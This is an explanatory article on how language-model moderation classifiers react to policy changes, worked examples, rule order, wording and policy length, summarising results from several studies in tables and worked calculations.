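Weng and colleagues didn't check whether each change was right, but the dataset's human labels allow a rough comparison. Annotators labelled every transcript by both a strict and a lenient standard. In the researchers' main sample from this dataset, the two labels differed for exactly half of the transcripts. If the 200 transcripts had the same mix, DeepSeek-V3.2 changed its verdict on at least 41 where the two labels matched, and Claude Haiku 4.5 kept its verdict on at least 36 where they differed. These mismatches aren't necessarily errors, because the annotators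 applied the dataset's standards rather than these two policies.

GPT-5.6-sol is the newest model in any of these experiments, so they don't show how well models released in late 2026 follow such changes.

### Is it easier to loosen a policy or to tighten it?

Comparing the strict and lenient policies doesn't show whether removing or reversing a rule flips the verdict, even though almost every change between them went from flag to allow. The models judged each transcript separately under each policy, so neither verdict came first. The 141 transcripts that DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged under the strict policy and allowed under the lenient one could equally be counted as changes from allow to flag.

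PolicyShiftBench partly answers this question. Half of its cases require one verdict and half require the other, so we can calculate from a model's accuracy and F1 how often it was right on each kind of case.

| Model | Right when the policy required a flag | Right when the policy required allow |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30% | 85% |

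All three were much better at respecting permissions than at enforcing restrictions. Many of the restrictions concern things that most people consider harmless, such as alcohol, brand logos and licence plates, so the models would tend to allow them by default. Other models err in the opposite direction. Qwen2.5-VL-3B flagged nearly everything in half of this benchmark, and DynaGuard-8B kept flagging conversations after the relevant rule was removed. Models may follow an edit more easily when it matches what they would have done anyway, whether it loosens or tightens the policy.

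The benchmark in *SingGuard* (2026), a paper from Ant Group, separates the two directions by design. It has 2,000 cases in which the rules change, divided equally into four groups:

- The item was unsafe, but the active rules no longer cover it, so the model should now allow it.
- The item was safe, but a new rule forbids it, so the model should now flag it.
- The item was unsafe and a new rule still forbids it.
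- The item was safe and none of the active rules apply to it.

A model that gave every item its original label, ignoring the change, would get the last two groups right and score 50%. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 64.7% overall, and a model that Ant Group trained for the task scored 74.2%. An overall score can't show whether new rules or withdrawn ones are harder for a model to apply correctly.

Even separate scores for the first two groups would need careful interpretation, because the items that become allowed are harmful under the standard rules, while those that become forbidden started out as harmless. A model might score poorly on the first group because it tends to keep flagging violent images, rather than because loosening a policy is harder in general. A fairer comparison would use items close to the boundary on both sides, such as a mild insult that the forum decides to allow and a slightly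 milder one that it decides to ban.

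## What do worked examples add, and do they override the rules?

A policy writer can explain a rule by solving a few cases as well as by describing it. The forum's two worked examples are "You're trash, log off" (flag) and "She keeps calling me trash, please help" (allow). A model could learn several things from them:

- The output format, which is a single word, "flag" or "allow".
- How common each verdict is. One of each might suggest that half of all posts break the rule, though on this forum only 3% do.
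- A link between a kind of post and a verdict, such as "posts that ask for help are allowed".
- Where a boundary lies. Both posts contain the same insult, but one writer aims it at the reader and the other reports it.

A model that learned only to link requests for help with allowing a post would wrongly allow "Please help, this trash keeps posting". To apply the exception properly, it has to learn where the exception stops applying. Researchers try to separate these effects by changing the labels, mix or order of the examples while keeping the rest of the prompt the same.

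### Wrong labels, common labels and order

Min and colleagues found in 2022 that examples can help even when some of their labels are wrong. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), reviewing this research in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, explain that such examples still convey the format, the kind of text to expect and the available labels. Wei and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models are better at ignoring a label's usual meaning when the examples reverse it. A more capable model may therefore be more likely to follow an example whose label is out of date.

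The mix and order of examples also affect which label a model chooses. As Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) recount in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Zhao and colleagues (2021) found that GPT-3 favoured the most common label among its examples. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2022) found that reordering the same examples could change accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. Models can favour the labels that come last, which *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) calls recency label bias.

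Ahmad and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B accept or reject answers to questions about videos by comparing them with reference answers. The prompt contained four worked examples, and the researchers varied how many were acceptances while keeping the same 200 answers from each of two datasets. Two people also judged every answer, and another model settled their disagreements.

| Worked examples in the prompt | Accepted, NExT-QA (human labels: 56.5%) | Accepted, MSVD-QA (human labels: 63.5%) |
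|---|---|---|
| 1 accepted, 3 rejected | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 accepted, 2 rejected (two sets) | 55.5% and 55.0% | 61.5% and 66.0% |
| 3 accepted, 1 rejected | 86.0% | 83.0% |

With three accepted examples instead of two, the model's acceptance rate rose by about 30 percentage points on NExT-QA and 20 on MSVD-QA. Only about half of the extra acceptances on NExT-QA were right, so the model had become more lenient but no more accurate. Three rejected examples had no comparable effect. With balanced examples, the model accepted about as many answers as people did, so its verdicts don't show the existing lean towards acceptance that Ahmad and colleagues suggest.

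The jump also depends on a single set of examples, which had a different mix of question types from the others. Results from prompts with only one example support the finding, since the model's acceptance rate was 5 to 7 points higher on average when that example was an acceptance. *BiasICL* (2025) found a steadier effect in models that read medical images. With the number of examples fixed, the share of positive verdicts rose almost linearly with the share of positive examples.

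The score also depended heavily on which examples were drawn. With one worked example, the score on NExT-QA ranged from 53% to 71% across five random draws. The best draw beat the prompt without examples by 16 points, but the average gain was 5.9 points and not statistically significant. A forum that sees an improvement with one set of examples should therefore try several more sets. If it uses a threshold to turn probabilities into flags, it should also reset the threshold whenever it changes the examples.

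### Examples in place of a detailed policy

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar and colleagues tested whether examples could replace most of Bluesky's written policy. The prompt kept the one-sentence description of each category but replaced the rationale and enforcement details with ten posts for each of nine kinds of violation, plus ten safe posts. Bluesky's moderation service had labelled the violations, and the safe posts came from verified organisations.

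The researchers chose examples by taking posts at random, picking typical posts (those closest to the average meaning of their category), or searching for the posts most similar to the one under review. Typical posts worked best for most models. Across ten models, 13.6% of harmless posts from a random sample were wrongly flagged with typical examples, 17.2% with random ones and 28.7% with similar ones. Llama 4's flag rate rose from 23.1% with typical examples to 49.2% with similar ones, though human labellers flagged only 2.4% of the posts. Gemini 3.5 Flash's flag rate stayed below 6% with all three methods.

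The table compares the full written policy with typical examples on the random posts.

| Model | Flag rate, policy → examples | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.9% → 3.0% | 0.55 → 0.53 | 0.67 → 0.67 | 0.60 → 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.8% → 7.1% | 0.42 → 0.31 | 0.67 → 0.92 | 0.52 → 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4.5% → 7.8% | 0.31 → 0.27 | 0.58 → 0.88 | 0.41 → 0.42 |

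Gemini did about equally well with the examples and the full policy. The other two models also had similar F1 scores with both prompts, but their mistakes changed with the prompt. If the sample has 24 violations, as the scores imply, Gemma 4 caught 22 of them with the examples and 16 with the policy. It also made about 49 wrong flags with the examples, compared with 22 with the policy. An operator who worries most about missed violations might accept the extra wrong flags. The other open models, such as the Qwen family, did worse with examples than with the full policy.

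Adding examples also made judging posts much more expensive, largely because many examples contained images. The cost of judging the whole benchmark rose from $41 to $113 with Gemini and from $63 to about $2,000 with GPT-5.6, while Gemma 4 ran about 6.5 times slower. Choosing examples similar to each post cost even more, because each post needs a new set and the model can't reuse earlier computation. Google's safety filter blocked 11.4% of requests about the moderated posts when the prompt contained examples, compared with at most 0.7% when it contained only written policy. The explicit images among the examples probably triggered the filter.

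Majumdar and colleagues didn't combine the examples with the full policy, because the prompts would have been too long. Their experiment therefore compares two ways of conveying a policy, and doesn't show what examples add to detailed rules.

### Do too few safe examples explain the extra flags?

The experiments on example balance suggest that a mix as lopsided as ninety violations and ten safe posts could raise the flag rate. The open models also had three chances to flag each post, because the examples didn't all fit into one prompt. These models judged sexual, graphic and hostile content in separate calls, and a post counted as flagged if any call flagged it. If a model wrongly flagged 5% of harmless posts in each call, and its errors were independent across calls, it would flag 14% of them overall (1 − 0.95³).

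But the mix and the number of calls were the same for typical and similar examples, so they can't by themselves explain why similar examples caused twice as many wrong flags. The kind of safe post probably matters more than the number. If a user swears about the weather, the ten most similar posts labelled "rude" will probably contain swearing too, but the ten most similar posts from newspapers, universities and government agencies probably won't. In that case, the prompt contains many close matches labelled "rude" and none labelled "safe".

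The errors fit this explanation. The ten models wrongly labelled harmless posts "rude" 523 times with typical examples and 1,247 times with similar ones. Mislabelled examples may also have contributed. Human labellers judged about one in six of the benchmark's moderated posts to be safe, so some of the "violations" in the prompts were probably harmless by the standard the researchers used for scoring. A search for posts similar to a harmless one might find these mislabelled posts more often.

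A model also cannot learn an exception without suitable safe examples. Gemma 4 allowed 27 of the moderated posts under the full policy but flagged them when it had typical examples. Human labellers had judged 22 of the 27 safe. Several contained mild profanity or insults, such as "Performative horseshit". The written details allow crude language that isn't an attack on anyone, but posts from organisations' official accounts are unlikely to illustrate this exception.

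Mazzoni and Failla tested a more natural mix of examples on a version of the same benchmark that replaced images with text descriptions. For each post, they retrieved the five most similar posts regardless of label, so a harmless post could have mostly harmless examples. Their classifiers were System One Models, which read text as a language model does but return a choice or a probability directly instead of writing an answer. With examples, the accuracy of one of them, Jev, rose from 84.0% to 86.7%, and its F1 rose by 5.9 points to 79.1%. These figures imply that Jev caught about 120 more of the 1,105 violations and wrongly flagged only about 20 more of the 2,584 safe posts.

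Similar examples therefore don't always cause over-flagging. The supply of safe examples may explain the difference, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because the model, the number of examples and the source of their labels also changed. Majumdar and colleagues could test this explanation by repeating their experiment with safe posts from ordinary users and changing nothing else.

### When similar examples help

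Similar examples were much more useful in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, in which Mishra, Gupta and colleagues used the three political science codebooks from their audit of reassigned definitions. For each text, a program retrieved the most similar human-labelled texts, whatever their category. It retrieved 8 for party manifestos, 10 for protest events and 20 for political violence in Pakistan. The table gives F1 on the test sets. All the prompts include the codebook. The last column gives the score from choosing the most common label among the retrieved texts, without a language model.

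| Codebook | Model | No examples | Random examples | Similar examples | Vote of similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifestos | Mistral-7B | 0.404 | 0.396 | 0.551 | 0.515 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.485 | 0.490 | 0.570 | 0.515 |
| Protest events | Mistral-7B | 0.658 | 0.615 | 0.677 | 0.649 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.652 | 0.610 | 0.639 | 0.649 |
| Political violence | Mistral-7B | 0.548 | 0.635 | 0.774 | 0.760 |
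| | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.704 | 0.732 | 0.806 | 0.760 |

Similar examples raised scores substantially on manifestos and political violence but made little difference on protest events. Random examples always did worse than similar ones, and the paper's statement that they reduce F1 refers to this comparison. Compared with no examples, random examples lowered scores on protest events, barely changed them on manifestos and raised them on political violence.

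The vote did surprisingly well. For Mistral on manifestos, it recovered this share of the gain from similar examples:

(0.515 − 0.404) ÷ (0.551 − 0.404) = 0.111 ÷ 0.147 ≈ 75%

Across the development and test sets, the vote recovered 74% to 93% of Mistral's gain on manifestos and political violence. For Llama-3.3-70B, it recovered only 35% and 55% of the gain on the test sets. The retrieved labels therefore contain most of the information behind the smaller model's gain, but less of the information behind the larger model's.

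This doesn't prove that Mistral copied labels, but one case in the paper looks like copying. The text to classify was a sentence from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru: "As the economy improves, Plaid Cymru believes that everyone should benefit." The most similar example was about a successful economy for Wales and was labelled economic growth. Mistral gave the same label, but the correct one was market regulation, the label of the fourth example.

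The models improved on the vote most when the examples disagreed. On manifestos in the development set, when the two leading labels had almost equal support, the vote was right 29% of the time, compared with 48% for Mistral and 49% for Llama. When all eight examples had the same label, the vote was right 94% of the time, compared with 83% for Mistral and 89% for Llama. Both models therefore sometimes chose a different label from the one all the examples shared, and on balance this made them less accurate.

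Retrieval has two limits that matter for moderation. On manifestos, removing examples that came from the same document as the text being classified cut the gain by about half. Rare categories also had few useful examples. For texts in the "demonstration" category of the protest data, the program found an example with the correct label only 12% of the time. Similar examples lowered Llama's F1 on the protest data from 0.480 to 0.411 when every category counted equally. A forum facing a new kind of abuse would have the same problem, because its library would contain no examples of it.

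### Why similarity helped in one study and hurt in another

The political science program retrieved the nearest texts regardless of label, so the mix of labels was informative. If 15 of the 20 most similar reports were bombings, the new one probably was too. In the Bluesky study, the researchers retrieved ten posts for every label, so every prompt included ninety violations, even when the post being classified was innocent. Mishra and colleagues also tried retrieving two examples per category. On manifestos and political violence, this did significantly worse than retrieving the same total number of examples by similarity alone. It still beat using no examples, so forced balance alone doesn't explain the Bluesky result.

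The tasks differed too. The political science models chose among categories, and their example labels came from the same human-coded datasets as the correct answers. The Bluesky models had to find a few violations among mostly harmless posts, using examples that Bluesky had labelled and the researchers might have judged differently. No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so the explanation is partly a guess.

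Other studies disagree about how best to choose examples. *LazyReview* (2025), which classifies careless comments in scientific peer reviews, found that random examples worked better than examples similar to the text being classified, though either kind could work better than none. *Learn to Select* (2025) uses a small trained model to estimate which labels suit each text, then picks examples with a similar meaning and a similar spread of likely labels. It reports the best results to date on seven classification tasks.

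Random examples can also be worse than a short definition. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues on OpenAI's moderation texts, prompts with three random violations and three random safe texts had a mean F1 of 0.707 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.741 for Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 0.752 and 0.810 for the one-sentence definition. Qwen's F1 fell most on violence (0.782 to 0.645) and harassment (0.670 to 0.551), where a few cases can't represent everything the category covers. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) gives a similar reason for its finding that one example per label mostly failed to help five Llama models.

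### Do examples add anything to complete rules?

Mazzoni and Failla tested what worked examples add by giving their models every applicable rule, then adding five similar cases. The model had to name the broken rule or answer that no rule was broken. Adding the cases raised Jev's exact accuracy from 29.4% to 51.6% on sentences covered by Facebook's 41 hate speech policies, and from 52.7% to 65.1% on comments from six large Reddit communities.

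With examples, Jev identified the broken rule in 62.3% of violations in the Reddit communities, up from 37.1% without them. The share of acceptable comments it correctly left alone barely changed (68.3% to 67.8%), so it wasn't merely flagging more. The gain was smaller, 5.2 points, in a wider set of communities where it could retrieve only training cases. Since the model had the complete rules in both conditions, the examples must have added information it didn't get from the text, such as how moderators apply a vague rule in practice.

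The second model, Laya, shows that examples can raise a score without improving judgement. On a set of offensive and ordinary posts, similar examples raised its F1 from 57.3% to 59.3%, but its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 43.3%. Laya became much more likely to flag posts and almost unable to tell the two kinds apart. The rate at which it scored an offensive post above an ordinary one fell from 0.604 to 0.515, where 0.5 is chance. This measure doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging.

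### When examples contradict the definitions

Mishra and colleagues also made the examples and definitions disagree. They swapped two labels in each codebook, such as "assassination" and "terrorism", in the definitions, in the retrieved examples or in both. In the table, "new" definitions are the swapped ones, and "relabelled" examples have the swapped labels but the same text. The two columns with old definitions give F1 against the original labels, and the three with new definitions give it against the swapped labels.

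| Codebook | Model | Old definitions, old examples | Old definitions, relabelled examples | New definitions, no examples | New definitions, old examples | New definitions, relabelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifestos | Mistral-7B | 0.551 | 0.466 | 0.325 | 0.415 | 0.529 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.570 | 0.543 | 0.420 | 0.433 | 0.563 |
| Protest events | Mistral-7B | 0.677 | 0.515 | 0.349 | 0.221 | 0.567 |
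| | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.639 | 0.566 | 0.470 | 0.279 | 0.597 |
| Political violence | Mistral-7B | 0.774 | 0.455 | 0.245 | 0.370 | 0.739 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.806 | 0.430 | 0.562 | 0.392 | 0.793 |

Relabelled examples lowered every score under the old definitions, even though the definitions and category names still supported the original answer. The size of the drop depends partly on how many texts the swap affected. In the development sets, the two swapped categories made up about 18% of manifesto sentences, 51% of violence reports and 87% of protest reports.

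Another measure avoids this problem. It takes the texts that a model had placed in either of the two categories and counts how many moved to the other after the researchers relabelled the examples.

| Model | Codebook in the prompt? | Manifestos | Protest events | Political violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | No | 45% | 64% | 70% |
| | Yes | 26% | 44% | 65% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 71% | 69% | 89% |
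| | Yes | 9% | 20% | 79% |

Written definitions can therefore outweigh contradictory examples, but not reliably. With the codebook in the prompt, Llama mostly kept its original verdicts on manifestos and protests, but followed the relabelled examples on political violence. One possible reason is that the violence prompts contained 20 examples, about three quarters of which typically shared a label, while the manifesto prompts had only 8, about half of which shared a label. The test didn't vary the number of examples, so this is a guess. The prompts without the codebook also had no list of labels, so the difference between prompts with and without it reflects the whole codebook, not only its definitions.

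When the researchers relabelled the examples to match the new definitions, F1 was 0.114 to 0.401 higher than with the old labels. The effect was larger when they moved every definition to a different label. Mistral's F1 against the new definitions was then 0.02 to 0.03 with the old examples and 0.485 to 0.704 with relabelled ones.

The relabelled examples contain the new answers, so a model could score well by copying them, as the simple vote did with the original labels. These gains therefore don't show that the examples taught the models to use the definitions. A model would still need the definition to classify a text that resembles none of the examples.

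### Revising a policy that contains examples

Suppose the prompt for the forum's harassment policy includes the example "He called me a moron, can someone ban him?" with the verdict "flag". The forum then adds an exception for quoted abuse but forgets to update the example. The prompt now contains a rule that allows such posts and an example that flags one. In the exemption benchmark from Xiaohongshu, examples with old labels likewise left a classifier about as inaccurate as if the policy change had no effect.

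Keeping the old examples is sometimes better than removing them. In the label-swap experiment, old examples did worse than no examples for both models on protest events and for Llama on political violence. They did better in the other three cases, probably because they still helped with the categories that hadn't changed. On manifestos, for instance, the swap left more than four fifths of the texts unaffected.

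The forum should therefore judge every example again under the new policy and correct the verdicts that have changed. If it retrieves examples from a large library, it has to search the library for affected cases. An outdated example is retrieved only when a similar post comes in, so checking a few ordinary posts after the edit could easily miss it.

The label swap is a harsher test than an ordinary revision. Mishra and colleagues also changed labels consistently across all the retrieved examples and note that they didn't test isolated mistakes, so the harm from one outdated example among several correct ones remains unknown.

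### Borderline examples and reasons

Examples close to the boundary of a category should in principle help a model more than typical ones, since a typical insult shows little about where harassment ends. *MarginSel* (2025) selects such examples automatically. A language model lists the plausible labels for every training text and for the text under review. The method then picks training texts with the same set of plausible labels, so a post that could be either "rude" or "safe" gets examples that could also be either. The paper reports that this separates the categories significantly better than random selection.

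That seems to conflict with Bluesky, where typical posts worked best, but the Bluesky prompts had few safe posts near the boundary. Ambiguous cases can show both sides of a line only if some of them were allowed. A fair comparison would also balance the verdicts. The forum could copy the design of *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?* (2026), a study of loan defaults. A conventional classifier scores past cases. One prompt then uses the 12 cases that were hardest for it to classify, and another uses 12 that it classified correctly with the most confidence. Both prompts have the same instructions and six cases with each outcome.

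A matched pair would be more precise still, because its two posts differ only in the fact that decides the verdict:

- "My neighbour said, 'You're a worthless idiot.' Can a moderator help?" (allow)
- "My neighbour is right, you're a worthless idiot. Can a moderator help?" (flag)

Both posts mention a neighbour, contain the insult and ask for help, so a model can't tell them apart by any of these features. This makes such pairs a sensible choice for illustrating an exception, but none of the experiments described here compares them with the same number of unrelated examples.

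The same is true of adding a reason to each example, such as "allow, because the writer is reporting the insult". With a reason, the model could see which feature of the post matters instead of having to infer it from the verdict alone. In *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems*, a model classed the slur-like phrase "Korean stick" as a general insult. It changed its answer to discrimination when the prompt included guidance that distinguished ordinary insults from those tied to a protected group. This is one chosen case, and the guidance was a general rule, not a reason attached to an example.

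*Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) measured how examples with model-written reasons affect dementia prediction from medical histories. Adding the examples raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.510 to 0.654. The share of the model's own explanations that mentioned signs of neurological illness or delirium also rose, from 13% to 80%. But the comparison prompt had no examples, so the gain could have come from the cases themselves rather than the reasons. To find out what the reasons contribute, the forum would have to test the same examples with and without them, and include posts where copying the verdict of the most similar example gives the wrong answer.

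## Do the length, order and wording of the policy matter?

Reordering a policy's rules or turning its sentences into bullet points doesn't change what the policy requires, so every verdict should stay the same. Any verdicts that change anyway are noise. A new exception does change the requirements, so some verdicts should change, but an operator can attribute the changes to the exception only if they exceed this noise. The same test applies to a worked example.

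The forum's exception changed 40 verdicts out of 1,000. Suppose that putting version A into bullet points, with no new rule, changes 30. These counts are close, but the direction of the changes is more informative. All 40 changes from the exception went from flag to allow, whereas changes from the layout might go both ways, with perhaps 16 posts newly flagged and 14 newly allowed.

Some noise occurs without any edit. When Weng and colleagues reran an identical prompt, up to 6.8% of verdicts changed, depending on the model. Reordering rules, however, can change what the policy means, for example if it says "apply the first rule that matches" or refers to "the exceptions above".

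### The same rules in different layouts

Palla and colleagues tested layout and style with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They used 2,115 playlist requests written by users of a music platform. The model had to label each request as harmless or choose the category it violated, such as hate or self-harm. The researchers wrote the same policy in plain text and in three data formats (XML, YAML and JSON). Accuracy differed between the four, but the paper shows the spread only in a chart, without exact numbers. This is a reason to test a layout before using it, but not to prefer any particular one.

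They also rewrote the policy in five styles and averaged five runs of each. The version with headings and bullet points gave the most accurate results, and the wordy version gave the least accurate. But some rewrites changed what the policy covers. The original hate policy covers requests that "incite violence or hatred", while the wordy version is broader and covers those with "the potential to incite or provoke" it. The concise version leaves out gender expression. Some of the changed verdicts may therefore have been correct under the new wording.

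Prompts with similar average accuracy can also differ by category. In a further test with larger models, the bullet-point version and one written for human annotators had almost the same overall accuracy, but the annotators' version was about five points more accurate on hate. Larger models were less sensitive to style, but it still affected them. Çelebi and Penczynski, whose economics codebooks were unusually thorough, found that layout rarely mattered when the prompt contained the full codebook. Lu and colleagues cite this kind of sensitivity to style as a reason for voting by past cases.

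### Reworded instructions and swapped letters

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured separately how such changes affect wrong flags and missed violations. The prompt offers two answers, (A) to flag the item and (B) not to. One variant rewords the instruction, and another swaps the two letters. The table gives results on about 200 descriptions of everyday actions. Roughly half describe immoral actions, and the models were supposed to flag only those. Each cell shows the percentage of acceptable actions flagged, then the percentage of immoral ones missed.

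| Model | Original prompt | Reworded | Letters swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 / 0 | 93 / 3 | 42 / 17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12 / 47 | 12 / 51 | 20 / 25 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26 / 6 | 30 / 6 | 4 / 46 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 3 / 80 | 6 / 50 | 73 / 2 |

Swapping only the answer letters raised the share of items OLMo flagged from about 12% to about 85%. It chose (B) more than 80% of the time in both versions, so it was mostly picking that letter regardless of what it stood for. Across the four models and three test sets, swapping the letters changed which type of error was more common in 4 of the 12 combinations of model and test set, and rewording did so in 1. Rewording could still have a large effect without changing which error was more common. On another test set, it cut the share of harmless items that Llama wrongly flagged from 97% to 49%.

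Randomness can't explain these results, because rerunning the original prompt with different random seeds barely changed the error rates. But all four models are small and date from 2024, and Hu used one general instruction for every test set instead of a detailed policy for each. A model with little guidance can more easily be swayed by the form of the question. A forum that asks the model to answer "flag" or "allow" instead of a letter would at least avoid a preference for one letter.

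### Shuffled rules

Li and colleagues, who deleted broken rules in the test described earlier, also gave each model the same items with the rules in their original order and in changed orders, including reversed and random ones. The table shows accuracy and the consistency rate, which is how often a verdict stayed the same when the order changed.

| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, shuffled | Consistency |
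|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 72.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 77.3% | 77.7% | 89.1% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.7% | 67.1% | 65.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 74.2% | 86.7% |

DynaGuard-8B, the guard model trained on custom rules, lost 7.4 points when the order of the rules changed. That is over four times the 1.7 points that Casanova and colleagues' models gained from the right definition. The two figures come from different models and tasks, but they show that the order of the rules can matter as much as their content.

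Accuracy understates how much shuffling the rules changes a model's verdicts. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B was about equally accurate with the original and shuffled orders, but its consistency rate implies that about 11% of its verdicts changed, so roughly as many must have become right as became wrong. GuardReasoner-3B, a guard model that reasons before giving a verdict, was the least consistent and became more accurate when the rules were shuffled, so the original order wasn't better for every model.

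Li and colleagues also point to the high standard deviations of the consistency rates, 31 to 47 points, as a sign that many verdicts flip arbitrarily. These add no information. If each comparison counts simply as "same" or "changed", the mean determines the standard deviation. For Qwen3-4B it has to be

√(0.7964 × 0.2036) = 0.4027

which is exactly the 40.27 points in the paper. The evidence of instability is the consistency rate itself, and part of that may come from the randomness that also appears when a model gets the same prompt twice.

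### How long should a policy be?

Results on policy length are mixed because longer policies usually differ in content too. Palla and colleagues built up each category from a one-line description. The hate policy, for example, gained clauses on slurs, calls for exclusion, dehumanising statements and praise for hate groups. Average accuracy rose as the policy grew, although some categories benefited more than others. The wordy rewrite was also longer than the original, but it added no useful rules and did worst. Palla and colleagues also cite earlier research in which models became less accurate when the relevant information moved to a different position and when inputs grew longer, even well below the maximum length.

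The download page for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the larger of its two policy-reading models, refers developers to a guide on writing policies. The notes in *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard* recommend 400 to 600 tokens, or roughly 300 to 450 English words, but say policies of about 10,000 tokens can still work. They attribute the recommended range to "early testing" and encourage developers to experiment, so it is a starting point rather than a measured limit. They also advise against words such as "generally" and "usually", which leave the model to decide when a rule applies.

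By this estimate, 10,000 tokens is about 7,500 words. Meta's 26,300-word policy would be far too long for one prompt, as would X's and TikTok's. Bluesky's 3,000-word policy is well above the recommended range, but with other models it gave better results than one-sentence descriptions. This result is compatible with the recommendation if the recommended range is for a single category, since Bluesky's policy covers at least nine categories and averages no more than about 330 words for each.

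### Several policies at once

A platform with rules on harassment, spam and privacy could put them all in one prompt. OpenAI tested its models this way, using the strict count described earlier.

| Model | Items right under every policy |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |

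These scores look poor partly because the scoring is strict. If a model judges ten policies independently and is right 90% of the time on each, it gets all ten right only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). To get all ten right 90% of the time, it would need to be right about 99% of the time on each.

OpenAI doesn't say how many policies each prompt contained. If there were ten and the errors were independent, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b would have been right on 92.6% of individual judgements, and gpt-oss-120b, the general model it was built from, on 89.4%. The 14-point gap in the table could therefore come from a gap of about 3 points per judgement. Errors probably cluster on difficult items, though, so a model could reach the same score with lower accuracy on each policy.

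The test doesn't show that combining policies confuses a model. Ten separate calls, each 90% accurate, would also all be right only 35% of the time. To measure whether it does, OpenAI would have to judge the same items under each policy alone and compare those verdicts with the combined prompt's.

### One policy per call

Giving each policy its own call would prevent the other policies from interfering and make their order irrelevant. The operator could also see which policy caused a flag and set a separate threshold for each. But none of the experiments described here compares separate calls with a combined prompt, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

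Wrong flags can still accumulate across calls, as with the three calls per post in the Bluesky experiment. Ten calls also cost more than one, although a server can process a fixed policy once and reuse the result. In *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems*, this cut the average response time for a fixed prompt of about 4,500 tokens from 4.9 seconds to 0.3.

### Splitting a policy into questions

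An operator can also divide a single policy into yes-or-no questions and let an ordinary program combine the answers. The forum's harassment policy might become:

- Does the post contain an insult aimed at a person?
- Is every insult in the post a quotation?
- Is the writer reporting abuse or asking for help?

The program flags the post if the first answer is yes, unless the other two are also yes. The model no longer has to decide whether the exception outweighs the main rule, because the program does that. For the post "He called me a worthless idiot, which is rich coming from a pathetic liar", the second answer is no, so the program flags it.

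The model can still misread the post. If each answer independently has a 90% chance of being right, the program allows a genuine report of abuse only 83% of the time, the same as in the earlier three-step example. But it flags "You worthless idiot" 89% of the time.

Splitting a policy into questions predates current prompting. *Cross-Policy Compliance Detection via Question Answering* (Saeidi, Yazdani and Vlachos, 2021) did this with government policies and found that annotators agreed more and worked faster, which largely made up for the extra labels required. *Content Moderation for Evolving Policies using Binary Question Answering* (Mullick, Bhambhani and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to moderation at LinkedIn. Its commercial spam policy has one question about intent, which asks whether the text promotes or sells illegal or regulated goods, and 17 about products such as cryptocurrency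 or prescription drugs. A post is spam if the answer is yes to the intent question and at least one product question. The operator changes the policy by adding or removing questions.

Mullick and colleagues trained small, older language models (such as BERT) to answer these questions, and compared them with the same models trained only to label posts as spam or clear. The table gives average recall across four models, with the threshold set so that 95% of flags were correct.

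| Test | Ordinary classifier | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Spam, all products in the training data | 41.4% | 48.2% |
| Spam, products added after training | 11.4% | 33.7% |
| Hate speech | 78.8% | 85.9% |

The questions helped most after a policy change, though the models still missed two thirds of the newly banned posts. The questions also cut the rate of wrong flags from 71% to 40% on 116 posts that were hateful but didn't target a trait such as race or sex, and so weren't hate speech under the policy.

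The ordinary classifier never saw the policy text, so the gains may come from giving the model any written policy, whether split or whole. The experiment also used thousands of labelled examples and models much weaker than today's, so it can't show whether a current model does better with separate questions than with one complete policy. *Asking For It* (2025) extended the approach by training models to find which of a community's rules a post breaks. These models outperformed earlier methods on communities and rules absent from the training data, although their accuracy still declined there.

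Mullick and colleagues reduced the number of questions by asking the intent question first and continuing only if the answer was yes. If 60 of 1,000 posts pass that stage, the system asks 1,000 + 60 × 17 = 2,020 questions instead of 18,000. However, if the intent question misses a violation, the system never asks the other 17 questions about that post.

### Retrieving only the relevant rules

Another way to shorten the prompt is to search a library of rules for each item and include only the closest matches. *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* tests this on a working moderation system with a library of more than 105,000 short notes. Each note describes when it applies, a common mistake and the correct decision, sometimes with an example. A program extracted the notes from about 300,000 labelled items, so they are closer to lessons from past cases than to clauses of an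 official policy.

Every prompt listed all the categories, and Qwen3-8B had to name the exact category for each of 934 violations and 566 harmless items. The fixed summary condensed the 100 notes the system had retrieved most often.

| Notes in the prompt | Prompt length (tokens) | Exact category right | Violations missed | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,260 | 46.7% | 4.3% | 6.4% |
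| Random notes | 4,120 | 57.0% | 9.1% | 4.4% |
| Fixed summary | 4,520 | 69.4% | 5.3% | 5.2% |
| 50 most retrieved notes | 18,100 | 63.1% | not given | not given |
| 10 retrieved notes | 3,310 | 82.1% | 1.2% | 7.1% |

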